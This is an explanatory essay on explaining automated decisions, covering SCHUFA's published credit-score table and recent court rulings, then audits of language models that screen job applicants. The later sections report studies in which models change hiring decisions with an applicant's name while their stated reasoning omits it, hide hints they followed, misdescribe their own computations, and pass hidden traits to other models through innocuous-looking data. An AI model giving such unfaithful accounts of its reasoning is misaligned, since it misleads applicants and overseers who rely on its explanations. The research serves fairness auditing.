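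Take an invented woman who has rented the same flat for 25 years. She has never missed a payment or taken out an instalment loan, and her bank account and credit card are both old enough for full marks. She then moves to another town to be near her daughter and orders furniture and appliances from four online shops, each of which asks SCHUFA about her. Using the point values that Jäger took from SCHUFA's website in March 2026, her scores are:

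| Criterion | Possible points | Before the move | Two months after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment defaults | 100–264 | 264 (none) | 264 |
| Age of oldest bank contract | 0–69 | 69 | 69 |
| Age of oldest credit card | 0–81 | 81 | 81 |
| Time at current address | 0–94 | 94 (20 years or more) | 0 (up to seven months) |
| Age of newest credit line | 0–36 | 36 (has none) | 36 |
| Enquiries and new contracts for accounts and cards, past 12 months | 0–117 | 117 (none) | 117 |
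| Enquiries from outside banking, past 12 months | 0–99 | 99 (none or one) | 0 (four or more) |
| Instalment loans taken out, past 12 months | 0–66 | 66 (none) | 66 |
| Longest remaining term of an instalment loan | 0–61 | 61 (has none) | 61 |
| Record on instalment loans | 0–19 | 9 (never had one) | 9 |
| Mortgage or guarantee | 0–55 | 0 (neither) | 0 |
| Identity check | 0–38 | 38 (done) | 38 |
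| **Total** | **100–999** | **934** | **741** |

She has lost 193 points despite paying every bill. Because the criteria do not interact, she can see exactly why. The move lowered her score by 94 points and the enquiries lowered it by 99, whatever else is in her file. For any single change to the data, the table provides the kind of answer the EU court suggested.

The table would also help somebody with a mistake in their file. If SCHUFA wrongly recorded that the woman had only just settled an unpaid debt, she would get 100 points for the first criterion instead of 264. The loss of 164 points would shrink to 129 after a year and 112 after two. SCHUFA publishes the points needed to work this out, whereas Glenn Rodríguez had to estimate the effect of a mistake from other prisoners' COMPAS forms.

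The score is less regular than the addition suggests. The points jump at the edges of bands, for example when somebody has spent seven months at an address. If a person has an unpaid default, SCHUFA tells the company about the default instead of giving a score. It also calculates no score for people it has known for less than six months and who have no bank contract.

One action can change several criteria at once. Suppose the woman buys a car with a seven-year instalment loan. She loses at least 70 points: all 61 for the remaining term, the 9 for her record, and some of the 66 for new loans. Once she has repaid the loan properly, she gets 19 points for her record, ten more than if she had never borrowed. Whether borrowing helps or hurts her score depends on when she checks it, even though the points for each line in the table are fixed.

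### A score people can add up but not accept

Consumer advice centres soon received complaints. *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026), a report by their national federation, vzbv, analyses cases from March to May 2026. The federation selected striking cases, so they don't show how common any problem is.

One man had no debts and more than €300,000 that he could draw on at any time, yet he scored 695. This was possible because none of the twelve criteria in the table concerns income or savings. Other people objected to losing points for moving house or switching to a cheaper bank, and one asked what their flat had to do with their finances.

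These complaints are mostly about nonintuitiveness. People can see from SCHUFA's table that a long stay at one address earns up to 94 points, but not why someone who moves should be less likely to pay. Frequent moves may well predict missed payments in SCHUFA's records, perhaps because people often move after losing a job or a partner. But a person who moved for a better job gets the same deduction. To judge whether 94 points is reasonable, an outsider would need to know how SCHUFA derived the points and how well the score predicts with and without this criterion.

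Young people raised a related objection. According to Jäger, SCHUFA says that age is not one of its criteria. But one complainant says that full marks require having had a credit card for 15 years, which is impossible for a 22-year-old. The age of the oldest card is therefore a proxy for a person's age, at least at the top of the scale. SCHUFA replies that two thirds of people between 18 and 25 have a rating of good or excellent. The disadvantage therefore does not prevent most of them from getting a good rating, but it may still lower their scores.

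Other cases in vzbv's report don't involve the formula. Some people who asked why their rating had fallen got only a general explanation. One person asked SCHUFA to correct how long they had lived at an address, and SCHUFA offered to do so only if they provided an official certificate, which costs money. This person can use the published points to see how much the error lowers their score, but they still have to pay to get it fixed.

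### The scores that consumers don't see

A readable score helps only if companies use it. Jäger reports that about a quarter of SCHUFA's clients would use the new score at first, and SCHUFA estimates that half would do so by the end of 2026. Banks will not adopt it before 2028. Christine Steffen of the consumer advice centre in North Rhine-Westphalia therefore asked which score companies would use in the meantime and how SCHUFA would calculate it. A bank deciding on a loan in 2027 will presumably use one of the older scores.

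Gradual adoption of the new score would be a temporary problem, but in September 2026 reporters at the broadcaster NDR and the newspaper *Süddeutsche Zeitung* revealed that SCHUFA still offers other, more complex scores alongside it. ntv's *Bericht* (2026) calls these scores "invisible". SCHUFA has defended itself against the charge that it is less transparent than it claims to be. According to Rhein-Zeitung's *Schufa verteidigt neuen Score gegen Kritik an Intransparenz* (2026), companies can obtain additional credit data from SCHUFA on request.

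Under the two EU judgments, if a company rejected a customer based on a SCHUFA score other than the one with twelve criteria, SCHUFA would have to explain the score the company used and the procedure "actually applied". Explaining the twelve criteria would not be enough. But a customer who has just added up 934 points on a website has little reason to suspect that there is another score. If SCHUFA supplied only extra data and the company calculated its own score from them, the company would probably have to explain it.

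### What the German ruling of October 2026 requires

In 2023, four people asked SCHUFA to explain their scores. According to Schebitz's *SCHUFA-Auskunft* (2026), they received tables of the scores SCHUFA had sent out in the previous twelve months, with rating levels, probabilities of payment and the types of data used. The higher regional court in Dresden ordered SCHUFA to provide more information, and SCHUFA appealed.

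On 21 October 2026, the Federal Court of Justice set aside the Dresden rulings and sent all four cases back. Nicolas (2026), in *SCHUFA-Urteil*, reports the main points:

- SCHUFA does not have to explain the calculation of every score it produces. The duty arises when a score is decisive for something with serious consequences, such as a company's refusal of a contract.
- The person asking must prove this connection, but the standard is low. It is enough at first that SCHUFA sent a score to a company and that the company soon afterwards made an unfavourable decision. The courts then presume that the score was decisive.
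- If the duty exists, the information that SCHUFA sent in 2023 was not sufficient.

The presumption solves a problem that the EU court had left to rejected customers. They cannot see a bank's files, so they could rarely prove how much weight the bank had given to the score. SCHUFA must now show that the bank had some other reason, and it will often need the bank's help to do so.

The Dresden court still has to decide how much detail SCHUFA must give. The four claimants may reword their requests, which the Federal Court of Justice found too vague. The Dresden court could require the weight of each criterion or accept a few counterfactuals, since C-203/22 allows some choice.

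Hubrig welcomes the presumption but calls the rest of the ruling a fatal decision. She argues that citizens should be able to question a scoring system before it excludes them, and that the ruling makes the right of access useful only for limiting damage afterwards. The GDPR's wording partly supports her, since "at least in those cases" does not rule out explanations in others. Courts have nonetheless tended to read the right narrowly. In a June 2026 judgment published by gesetzefinden.at (2026), Austria's highest administrative court also tied the duty to explain to a decision under Article 22. In OLG München's *Kein Unterlassungsanspruch gegen automatisiertes Scoring* (2025), a Munich appeal court similarly saw no basis for an injunction against scoring unless the claimant could point to a decision that rested on the score.

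Hubrig's objection is now somewhat weaker in practice for the new score, because anybody can look up the points before applying for anything. The ruling matters much more for the older and additional scores, which people cannot inspect in advance. They may not learn that such a score exists until a company turns them down.

### Three overlapping rights

Since 20 November 2026, people who apply for consumer credit have had a second right to an explanation, under Article 18(8) of the EU's Consumer Credit Directive. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act contains a third.

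| Right | Who must explain | When | What |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | Whoever makes the automated decision, including a bureau whose score is decisive | The decision is solely automated and has serious effects | The procedure and principles actually applied |
| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) | The lender | The credit check involves automated processing of personal data | The assessment, including the logic and risks of the processing and its effect on the decision |
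| AI Act, Article 86 | The organisation that uses a high-risk AI system | A decision based on the system's output has serious adverse effects | The system's role and the main elements of the decision |

The directive avoids the ping-pong problem for loans. Its duty to explain applies whenever the credit check involves automated processing, so a lender cannot escape it by having an employee approve the result. Applicants can also give their view and ask for a review of the decision. The lender can disclose its own cut-off, which a bureau does not know. However, it may not know how SCHUFA calculated the score, in which case the applicant will need to use both rights.

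The directive does not help people who want to rent a flat, or the Austrian customer who wanted an ordinary phone contract, because they are not asking for credit in the legal sense. They still depend on the GDPR.

The right to an explanation in Article 86 of the AI Act would cover credit scoring, which the Act lists as a high-risk use. Article 86 was due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the requirements for high-risk systems of this type until 2 December 2027 at the latest. The proposal would delay the part of the Act that defines these systems, not Article 86 itself, but the right would have little effect until that definition applies. Even then, it may add little for borrowers, because it applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right.

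A company might also argue that a table of twelve criteria is not an AI system, since the Act excludes software that only follows rules written by people. SCHUFA presumably used data to choose the points, which weakens the argument. If the argument succeeded, the Act would cover the complex scores but not the readable one, which seems sensible.

The Commission also proposed changes to the GDPR in November 2025. One would let companies use automated decisions for contracts even if a person could have made the same decision. This would make such decisions easier to justify, but people would keep the right to ask about their logic.

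Germany has added its own rule, § 37a of the Federal Data Protection Act, which took effect on 20 November 2026. Bundesregierung's *Auskunfteien und ihre Folgen für Verbraucherinnen und Verbraucher* (2026) describes detailed provisions on which data a score may use and what companies must disclose. The industry association Bitkom (2026) had objected to the draft's ban on address data. Such a ban mainly targets scores that penalise people for living in a poor neighbourhood. If courts extended it to how long somebody has lived at an address, SCHUFA would have to replace a criterion worth up to 94 points.

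### Did the law produce a simpler model?

The timing suggests that the EU judgments helped persuade SCHUFA to disclose how it calculates its score. SCHUFA had kept its weights secret for years with the approval of Germany's highest civil court. It published a full table of points a little over two years after the first EU judgment and 13 months after the second. A company that has to give millions of people a concise account of "the procedure and principles actually applied" can do so more easily if the calculation fits on one page.

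SCHUFA gives different reasons, citing changes in behaviour since 2016, such as more very small loans and greater use of comparison websites, and people's wish for transparency and control over their data. These reasons don't rule out legal pressure, and a company is unlikely to advertise that it acted because of a lawsuit. But no court ordered SCHUFA to simplify anything. The EU judgments allow a bureau to keep a complicated model as long as it can explain the results, and the German ruling requires it to do so only for people who have suffered a disadvantage.

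So far, the law seems to have encouraged a readable score alongside opaque ones. Companies may still buy the opaque scores because they predict better, since 250 criteria could capture something that twelve miss. Banks may also be slow to change their software and the models they have built around the old scores. Comparing the scores on the same borrowers would help settle this. If the new score predicted almost as well, Rudin's case for requiring readable models would apply to most of Germany's credit market. If it did much worse, companies would have a reason to keep buying the others, and SCHUFA would have to explain those too whenever they determined whether someone got a contract.

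The case is clearer for the period before 2023. The older score was probably a large but ordinary regression, and the EU court could give people a right to an explanation of it without any new mathematics. They had been unable to get one because a rule protected trade secrets and because the company that knew the logic did not make the decision. Someone whom a bank rejects in 2027 should therefore first ask which score SCHUFA sent.

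## Language models that screen job applicants

SCHUFA's new score uses twelve public criteria, but an employer that screens applicants with a large language model has no comparable list. The model, the kind of neural network behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, receives an instruction, a job description and the text of a résumé, and returns "yes", "no" or a few paragraphs of assessment.

The model splits the text into short pieces called tokens, turns each token into a list of numbers and passes these through the network's layers. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) tested models with 8 billion to 397 billion weights on job applications. Developers train such a model to predict the next token in a vast body of text and then to follow instructions, which doesn't require records of who got a job and did well in it. Rotterdam's critics could ask which old investigations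 its model had learned its rules from, but a rejected job applicant can't usefully ask the same about a language model, because its training text includes a large part of the internet.

Sensitive information is also harder to leave out. Amsterdam could drop nationality from its list of features, but a résumé has no field for race, and many parts of it can reveal race. In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) made 4,000 variants of 100 anonymised résumés, using languages, hobbies and volunteering to signal ethnicity and gender in Singapore. These details could materially change the outcome even though the résumés had no names.

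A language model can also write reasons for its answer, which no scorecard or X-ray network can do. If those reasons were accurate, much of the difficulty of explaining these models would disappear.

### One résumé under two names

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) changed only the names and pronouns on 111 information technology résumés, so that the same résumé appeared to come from a Black or White man or woman. They asked models whether to interview each candidate and compared the interview rates between groups. Every prompt included one of four warnings against discrimination, one of which explicitly forbade both favouring and penalising disadvantaged groups.

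Karvonen and Marks tested four open models with short prompts like those in earlier studies and found racial gaps of less than 2 percentage points. They then added details a real employer might include, such as the company's name, the job's location and text from its careers page. With Meta's text, the gap for one model, Mistral Small, rose from 2 to 11 points. For GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, it was between 6 and 9 points. Whenever a gap appeared, it favoured Black candidates over White ones and women over men.

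The gaps stayed about the same when the researchers deleted every phrase about people from all backgrounds from the text of Meta's careers page. Those phrases might otherwise have explained the direction of the gaps.

The three commercial models showed no measurable gap when they had to write brief reasoning before answering. The gap came back when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10 per cent of candidates. (That test used Claude 3.5 Sonnet instead of Claude 4 Sonnet, because the newer model rejected nearly everyone.) So the effect of a name depended on the company text, the answer format and how selective the employer was. These four variables interact, which is about as many as people could follow in Halford's bar charts, and a real prompt contains far more variables.

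### Do newer models do the same?

Three audits from 2026 help to answer this. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) came closest to a replication, testing seven models on the same collection of résumés, paired with job descriptions. Gao and colleagues gave 14 models more than 24,000 pairs of applications that differed only in the name. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) asked five models, most of them older, to estimate a salary for male and female versions of 2,484 résumés.

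| Audit | What the models decided | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Karvonen and Marks | Interview or not, with company details | Up to 12 points in favour of Black and female candidates |
| Arcuschin and colleagues | Interview or not, after written reasoning | 3 to 5 points, in the same directions |
| Gao and colleagues | Phone call or not, in one word | 2.1 points for White names in a 2023 model; from no clear gap to 3.0 points for Black names in later ones |
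| Keita and colleagues | Estimated salary | 1.0 to 2.8 per cent higher for men |

The direction in the first two rows is fairly well established for models from 2024 and 2025, but it doesn't hold for all language models. GPT-3.5, from 2023, favoured White and male names, and GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, showed no significant gap by race or sex. The GPT-5.4-mini result is encouraging but limited, because Gao and colleagues used a bare prompt with little more than the firm, job title and place, and Karvonen and Marks also found hardly any bias when they used bare prompts.

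The salary result shows the risk of judging a model by one kind of output. But the male and female versions also differed in wording ("technical lead" against "people manager"), which complicates the result. When Keita and colleagues used identical wording, a male name, title and pronouns still raised the salary estimate in some models. Where they could detect this effect, it explained between a third and three fifths of the gap.

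Average gaps also hide how many people a name affects. In Gao and colleagues' data, Llama-3.1-8B gave the two members of a pair different answers in 3,643 of 24,024 cases, or 15 per cent. Most of these cancelled out:

(2,183 − 1,460) / 24,024 = 3.0 per cent

The outcome favoured the Black name in about 2,183 pairs and the White name in 1,460. A regulator who looked only at the 3-point gap would miss most of the applicants whose answer depended on their name.

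### Reasons that leave out the name

Karvonen and Marks searched the models' written reasoning in the conditions where the gaps were statistically significant. Neither a keyword search nor a review by GPT-4o found any mention of race or sex as a factor. They then examined Claude 4 Sonnet, which has extra training in reasoning, in a setting where it selected Black and female candidates for interviews 10 to 11 percentage points more often. For 63 résumés, its decision changed with the candidate's identity, but its reasoning never mentioned it.

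In one of these pairs, the résumé listed about twenty years of military IT work and an engineering degree. When the name was "Tamika Williams", the model described the applicant as "interview-worthy despite some format issues". When the name was "Todd Baker", it cited the same experience but rejected him, partly because of an "outdated resume format". Each explanation is plausible by itself, so a recruiter who saw only one would have no reason to doubt it.

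One pair can't prove that the name changed the result, since a borderline candidate's result may change for many small reasons. The reasoning may therefore have been accurate in leaving out race for some of the 63 résumés. But the overall gap needs an explanation, and the reasoning didn't contain one.

Arcuschin and colleagues turned this comparison into an automatic test. One language model reads a few dozen applications and proposes traits that might matter. Another rewrites the applications with more or less of each trait, and the program compares the tested model's decisions. It reports a hidden bias if the trait has a statistically significant effect on the decisions but appears in the model's reasoning in no more than 30 per cent of the cases where the decision changed. Besides biases involving race and sex, the test found that the model QwQ-32B favoured candidates who spoke Spanish,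 although the job description didn't ask for any language. In a similar test on loans, Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, but religion appeared in its reasoning for only 12.4 per cent of the changed decisions.

The test can only find traits that a model proposes. It also relies on another model to judge what the reasoning cites, and its judgements matched people's 84 per cent of the time.

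Grok 4.1 Fast's reasoning mentioned one concept related to race in 67.5 per cent of ordinary cases, compared with 6 per cent for GPT-4.1. But a mention doesn't prove that the concept influenced the decision, and in loan decisions Grok's reasoning often mentioned a person's background only to dismiss it as irrelevant.

### How often does written reasoning reveal an influence?

Researchers have tested this more generally by asking a model a multiple-choice question twice, the second time with a hint, such as a remark that the user thinks the answer is B. If the model switches its answer to B, they check whether its reasoning mentions the hint. In a 2025 study of this kind, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1's 39 per cent.

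*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) repeated the test on 12 open models and 498 questions. The rates ranged from 39.7 to 89.9 per cent, so some models now do much better. But the rates depend on the type of hint and on how the cases are classified. Three ways of classifying the same cases gave rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

A rejected applicant would probably see only the final answer, not the longer reasoning that many models write first. Young counted keywords and found the hint in about 87.5 per cent of the reasoning texts but only 28.6 per cent of the final answers. Young interprets this as a sign that models suppress the information. The shorter length of the answers could explain part of the difference, but the applicant would be uninformed either way.

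A model's written reasoning affects its answer. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, a 2026 study, describes inserting sentences into models' reasoning, for example that the model should avoid mentioning Lincoln. The insertions reliably changed the answers, but the models rarely referred to them when later explaining their answers. Reasoning can therefore contribute to a model's answer and still leave out something important.

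A model can also misdescribe its method when no bias is involved. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced the computations inside Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59. One path estimated the size of the sum while another computed its last digit, 5, and together they gave 95. When asked how it had done this, the model described the method children learn at school, adding the units and carrying the 1. Anthropic, which makes Claude, suggests that the model learned to explain sums from people's explanations but had to find its own way of doing them.

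Karvonen and Marks suspect that a model's written reasoning is more reliable when the task is too hard to do without it. A model can screen a résumé without written reasoning, and almost any decision can be made to sound sensible. If a lender copied a model's stated reasons into a refusal letter, it could not be sure they were the factors "actually considered", as US credit rules require. Rerunning the model with one fact changed would give better evidence of what affected the decision than the model's stated reasons.

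### The same career in different words

Text can't vary continuously the way a debt ratio can, because there is no intermediate value between "managed" and "led". The nearest equivalent to testing a small change in a number is to reword the application without changing its meaning and check whether the model's answer stays the same.

Chen and Xiao (2026), in *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening*, invented 102 candidates for 17 occupations and wrote each résumé in five ways. One version turned bullet points into paragraphs, and another imitated the errors software makes when extracting text from a file. A model scored each résumé separately, and the researchers checked whether the same candidate still scored best.

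Across six small open models, the result of a comparison changed in 28.5 to 45.6 per cent of cases. The most accurate model, Llama-3.1-8B, put the stronger candidate first 78 per cent of the time, but its result changed in 30 per cent of comparisons. These rates probably overstate the harm, because a fifth of the pairs were equally qualified and the count includes ties that became narrow leads. With simple keyword matching, the result changed in only 4 to 5 per cent of comparisons, but the stronger candidate came first less than half the time, so stability alone is a poor reason to choose a method.

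Larger models look much steadier on questions with right answers. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, a 2026 study of the US law school admission test, gave 1,037 questions to models in three prompt formats:

| Model | Lowest accuracy | Highest accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 98.6% | 98.8% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 97.8% | 98.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97.8% | 98.6% |

With error rates this low, few individual answers can have changed between right and wrong. For GPT-5, the maximum between any two formats is 2.8 per cent (1.4 + 1.4). *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) tested questions with less clear answers, such as whether to protect a watercolour or a dog in a raincoat first when it starts to rain. It found no statistically reliable average shift in four models' choices when another model reworded 262 prompts, though individual answers may still have changed in opposite directions.

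Neither study tested hiring, where many candidates are close to the cut-off. Adding a page about company culture was enough to produce a racial gap in Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which belong to the same model families as two of the models with steady test results. Adding a page is a bigger change than rewording a question, but an employer would hardly expect it to alter how the model treats a name.

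### A love of owls in lists of numbers

Spanish fluency is visible on a résumé, but in *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud and colleagues (2025) found a correlation that nobody could have noticed by reading the data. They told a model to love owls and had it write lists of numbers. They then filtered the lists and used them to train a copy of the original model that had never been told to love owls. When asked for its favourite animal, the copy chose owls more than 60 per cent of the time, up from 12 per cent before this training.

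The numbers don't contain a code for "owl" that any model could read. The effect disappeared when the two models came from different base models. It seems to depend on their starting with the same weights, and a little algebra shows why. Let d be the small change in weights that gave the first model its love of owls, and let J describe how much each output moves when each weight moves. On any text, the first model's outputs then differ from the original's by about Jd. Training the copy to imitate those outputs, with squared error as the penalty, changes its weights by

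s = α · Jᵀ J d

where α is the step size. The overlap between the two changes is d · s = α · |Jd|², which can't be negative. A small step towards imitating the first model's numbers therefore never moves the copy's weights away from those of the first model, and usually moves them closer, whatever the numbers are about.

The surprising cues in the X-ray studies could usually be traced to something in the world, such as a hospital or a scanner, but here the cue can be traced only to another model's weights. This could matter for an employer that trains a small screening model on the outputs of a larger, related model. If the larger model favored certain applicants, the smaller one might learn to do the same, even if the employer checked the training data for names and other references to race. Cloud and colleagues didn't test hiring, but they found that traits more harmful than a preference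 for owls could pass between models this way.

### Removing race from the computation

Since warnings in the prompt didn't work reliably, Karvonen and Marks changed the model's internal numbers instead. At each layer, the text of a résumé produces long lists of numbers called activations. The researchers averaged these over texts about Black people and over texts about White people, and used the difference between the averages to find a direction, u, that tracks race. They did the same for sex. When the model read a new résumé, they replaced each list v with

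v′ = v − (v · u − b) u

Here v · u measures how far v lies along the direction, and b is the midpoint between the two groups. Suppose u = (0.6, 0.8), and the groups' averages lie at 2 and 8 along it, so b = 5. A résumé with v = (5, 5) lies at 7, so the correction subtracts 2u, which gives (3.8, 3.4) and moves the résumé to 5. Every other résumé also ends up at 5, so later layers can no longer use this measurement to distinguish applicants.

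The researchers found the directions using a separate set of invented texts, but the correction also worked on the real résumés. It typically reduced the gaps to less than 1 point, and always to less than 2.5. It also worked when the only clue to an applicant's race was membership in the alumni network of a historically Black or mostly White college. The correction lowered the models' scores on a general knowledge test by 0.1 to 3.7 points.

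In the realistic setting, the correction also raised Gemma-3 12B's overall acceptance rate from 53.5 to 67.0 per cent. The removal of bias can't fully explain this rise, though Karvonen and Marks attribute such changes mainly to it. If the acceptance rates of two groups of equal size differ by 12 points, moving both to the same point within that gap changes the average by at most 6 points. The correction evidently changed something else about how the model judged applicants.

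An employer also needs access to the model's internals to do this. Karvonen and Marks could correct the four open models, but not GPT-4o, Claude or Gemini, whose owners keep the weights secret.

### Can people read single neurons?

The correction removes one direction without explaining the rest of the decision. To explain the rest, researchers would like to interpret the model's parts. The smallest natural part is the neuron, a unit that adds up weighted inputs and passes on a number. Many neurons seem to respond to several unrelated concepts, which makes them harder to interpret.

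*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage et al., 2022) proposes that a model represents each concept by a pattern across several neurons because it needs more concepts than it has neurons. *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* illustrates this with two neurons that represent five concepts. "Dog" might be 0.5 on the first neuron and 0 on the second, and "apple" 1 and 0.5. Concepts can be confused when several are active at once, because "dog" and "heart" together may look like "apple". Such confusion is tolerable if most concepts are absent from most texts. In one experiment, a small network had to store 400 features in 30 neurons.

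On this view, reading neurons one at a time is misleading. Researchers therefore trained second networks, called sparse autoencoders, to split a model's activity into many more parts than it has neurons, with only a few parts active at once.

In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) questioned whether the second network, the autoencoder, is necessary. They found that the model's own neurons gave as sparse a description as autoencoders did, and they used the neurons to trace which parts of a model affected its output.

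The two sides may disagree less than it seems. A neuron could represent one concept in a cookery text and another in a legal one, so that it looks mixed across all texts but has a single meaning in any given case. That would be enough to explain one decision. An auditor could list the neurons that pushed Todd Baker's result towards "no" without relying on a second network, which only approximates the first and so adds errors.

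The list might still be too long to follow, and a label such as "military career" wouldn't show how that neuron combined with the others. To find out, the auditor would have to switch neurons off and see whether the answer changed. Readable neurons would make a model easier to investigate, but a decision that depends on thousands of them would still be too complex to understand. Whichever side is right about neurons, someone who only wants to know whether the name mattered can change the name and run the model again.

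### Two lawsuits over hiring software

Job applicants usually can't run the model that screens them, and often don't know one is being used. Two US lawsuits address different parts of this problem, and neither depends on whether the software is a language model.

In *Mobley v. Workday*, applicants claim that screening tools from Workday, a large supplier of personnel software, discriminated against them. Those allegedly disadvantaged include older, minority and disabled applicants, according to The Spokesman-Review's *AI weeds out older and minority job applicants, lawsuit against Workday claims* (2026). A central question is whether Workday is liable as well as the employers who use its tools. Workday argued that California's civil rights laws didn't apply, which the judge called "odd", according to Law360's *Workday Position In AI Bias Suit May Boomerang, Judge Says*. The judge refused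 to dismiss the claims in June 2026, according to Sellers's *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice* (2026). A hearing on whether the case can proceed as a class action is due in March 2027, according to Columbus' BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026).

Audits of general language models don't settle this case in Workday's favour, although most of the recent gaps were against White or male applicants. Workday's tools are different products, and the law protects those applicants too.

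Job applicants may be able to challenge a screening model for discrimination even if they can't explain how it works. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, the main US law against job discrimination, allows claims over practices that exclude one group more often than others without a good business reason. Applicants must normally identify the practice responsible. But if they show that the parts of a decision process can't be separated for analysis, the court may treat the whole process as one practice, and they can then base their claim on its overall results.

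Anyone testing a screening tool for bias needs data most of all. If about 30 per cent of applicants pass, it takes roughly 4,200 people in each group before a gap of 2 percentage points is twice its standard error. A single applicant or a small employer will never have that many, but a supplier that serves thousands of employers might. Workday's records, or a court order to rerun its tools with different names on the applications, could be more useful than an explanation of any one rejection, so secrecy is the main practical barrier.

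Applicants may get less help from the government than before. Mills (2026), in *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law*, reports that a June 2026 federal memo argued against enforcing claims based on unequal effects. Applicants can still bring these claims themselves because the statute provides for them.

A recruiter who makes the final decision may still follow a model's biased advice. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) describes an experiment in which 528 people screened résumés with advice from a simulated AI that favoured some races. Even when the bias was moderate, they followed the advice up to 90 per cent of the time. An employer may argue that the decision is still the recruiter's. The EU court dealt with a similar argument in the SCHUFA case by asking how strongly the company relied on the score.

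The 2026 suit *Kistler v. Eightfold AI* concerns secrecy. The applicants argue that Eightfold's scores are consumer reports under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, which also covers credit reports, and that nobody told them about these reports. On 1 October 2026, Mills described this theory as still being tested. If it succeeds, employers will have to tell applicants about such a report and get their permission first, and give them a copy before rejecting them because of it.

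An applicant could then find out that the software had recorded the wrong job title or missed a degree, and dispute the error. But the applicant, like Glenn Rodríguez with his COMPAS form, wouldn't know whether the mistake had affected the result unless the company agreed to correct the entry and run the model again.
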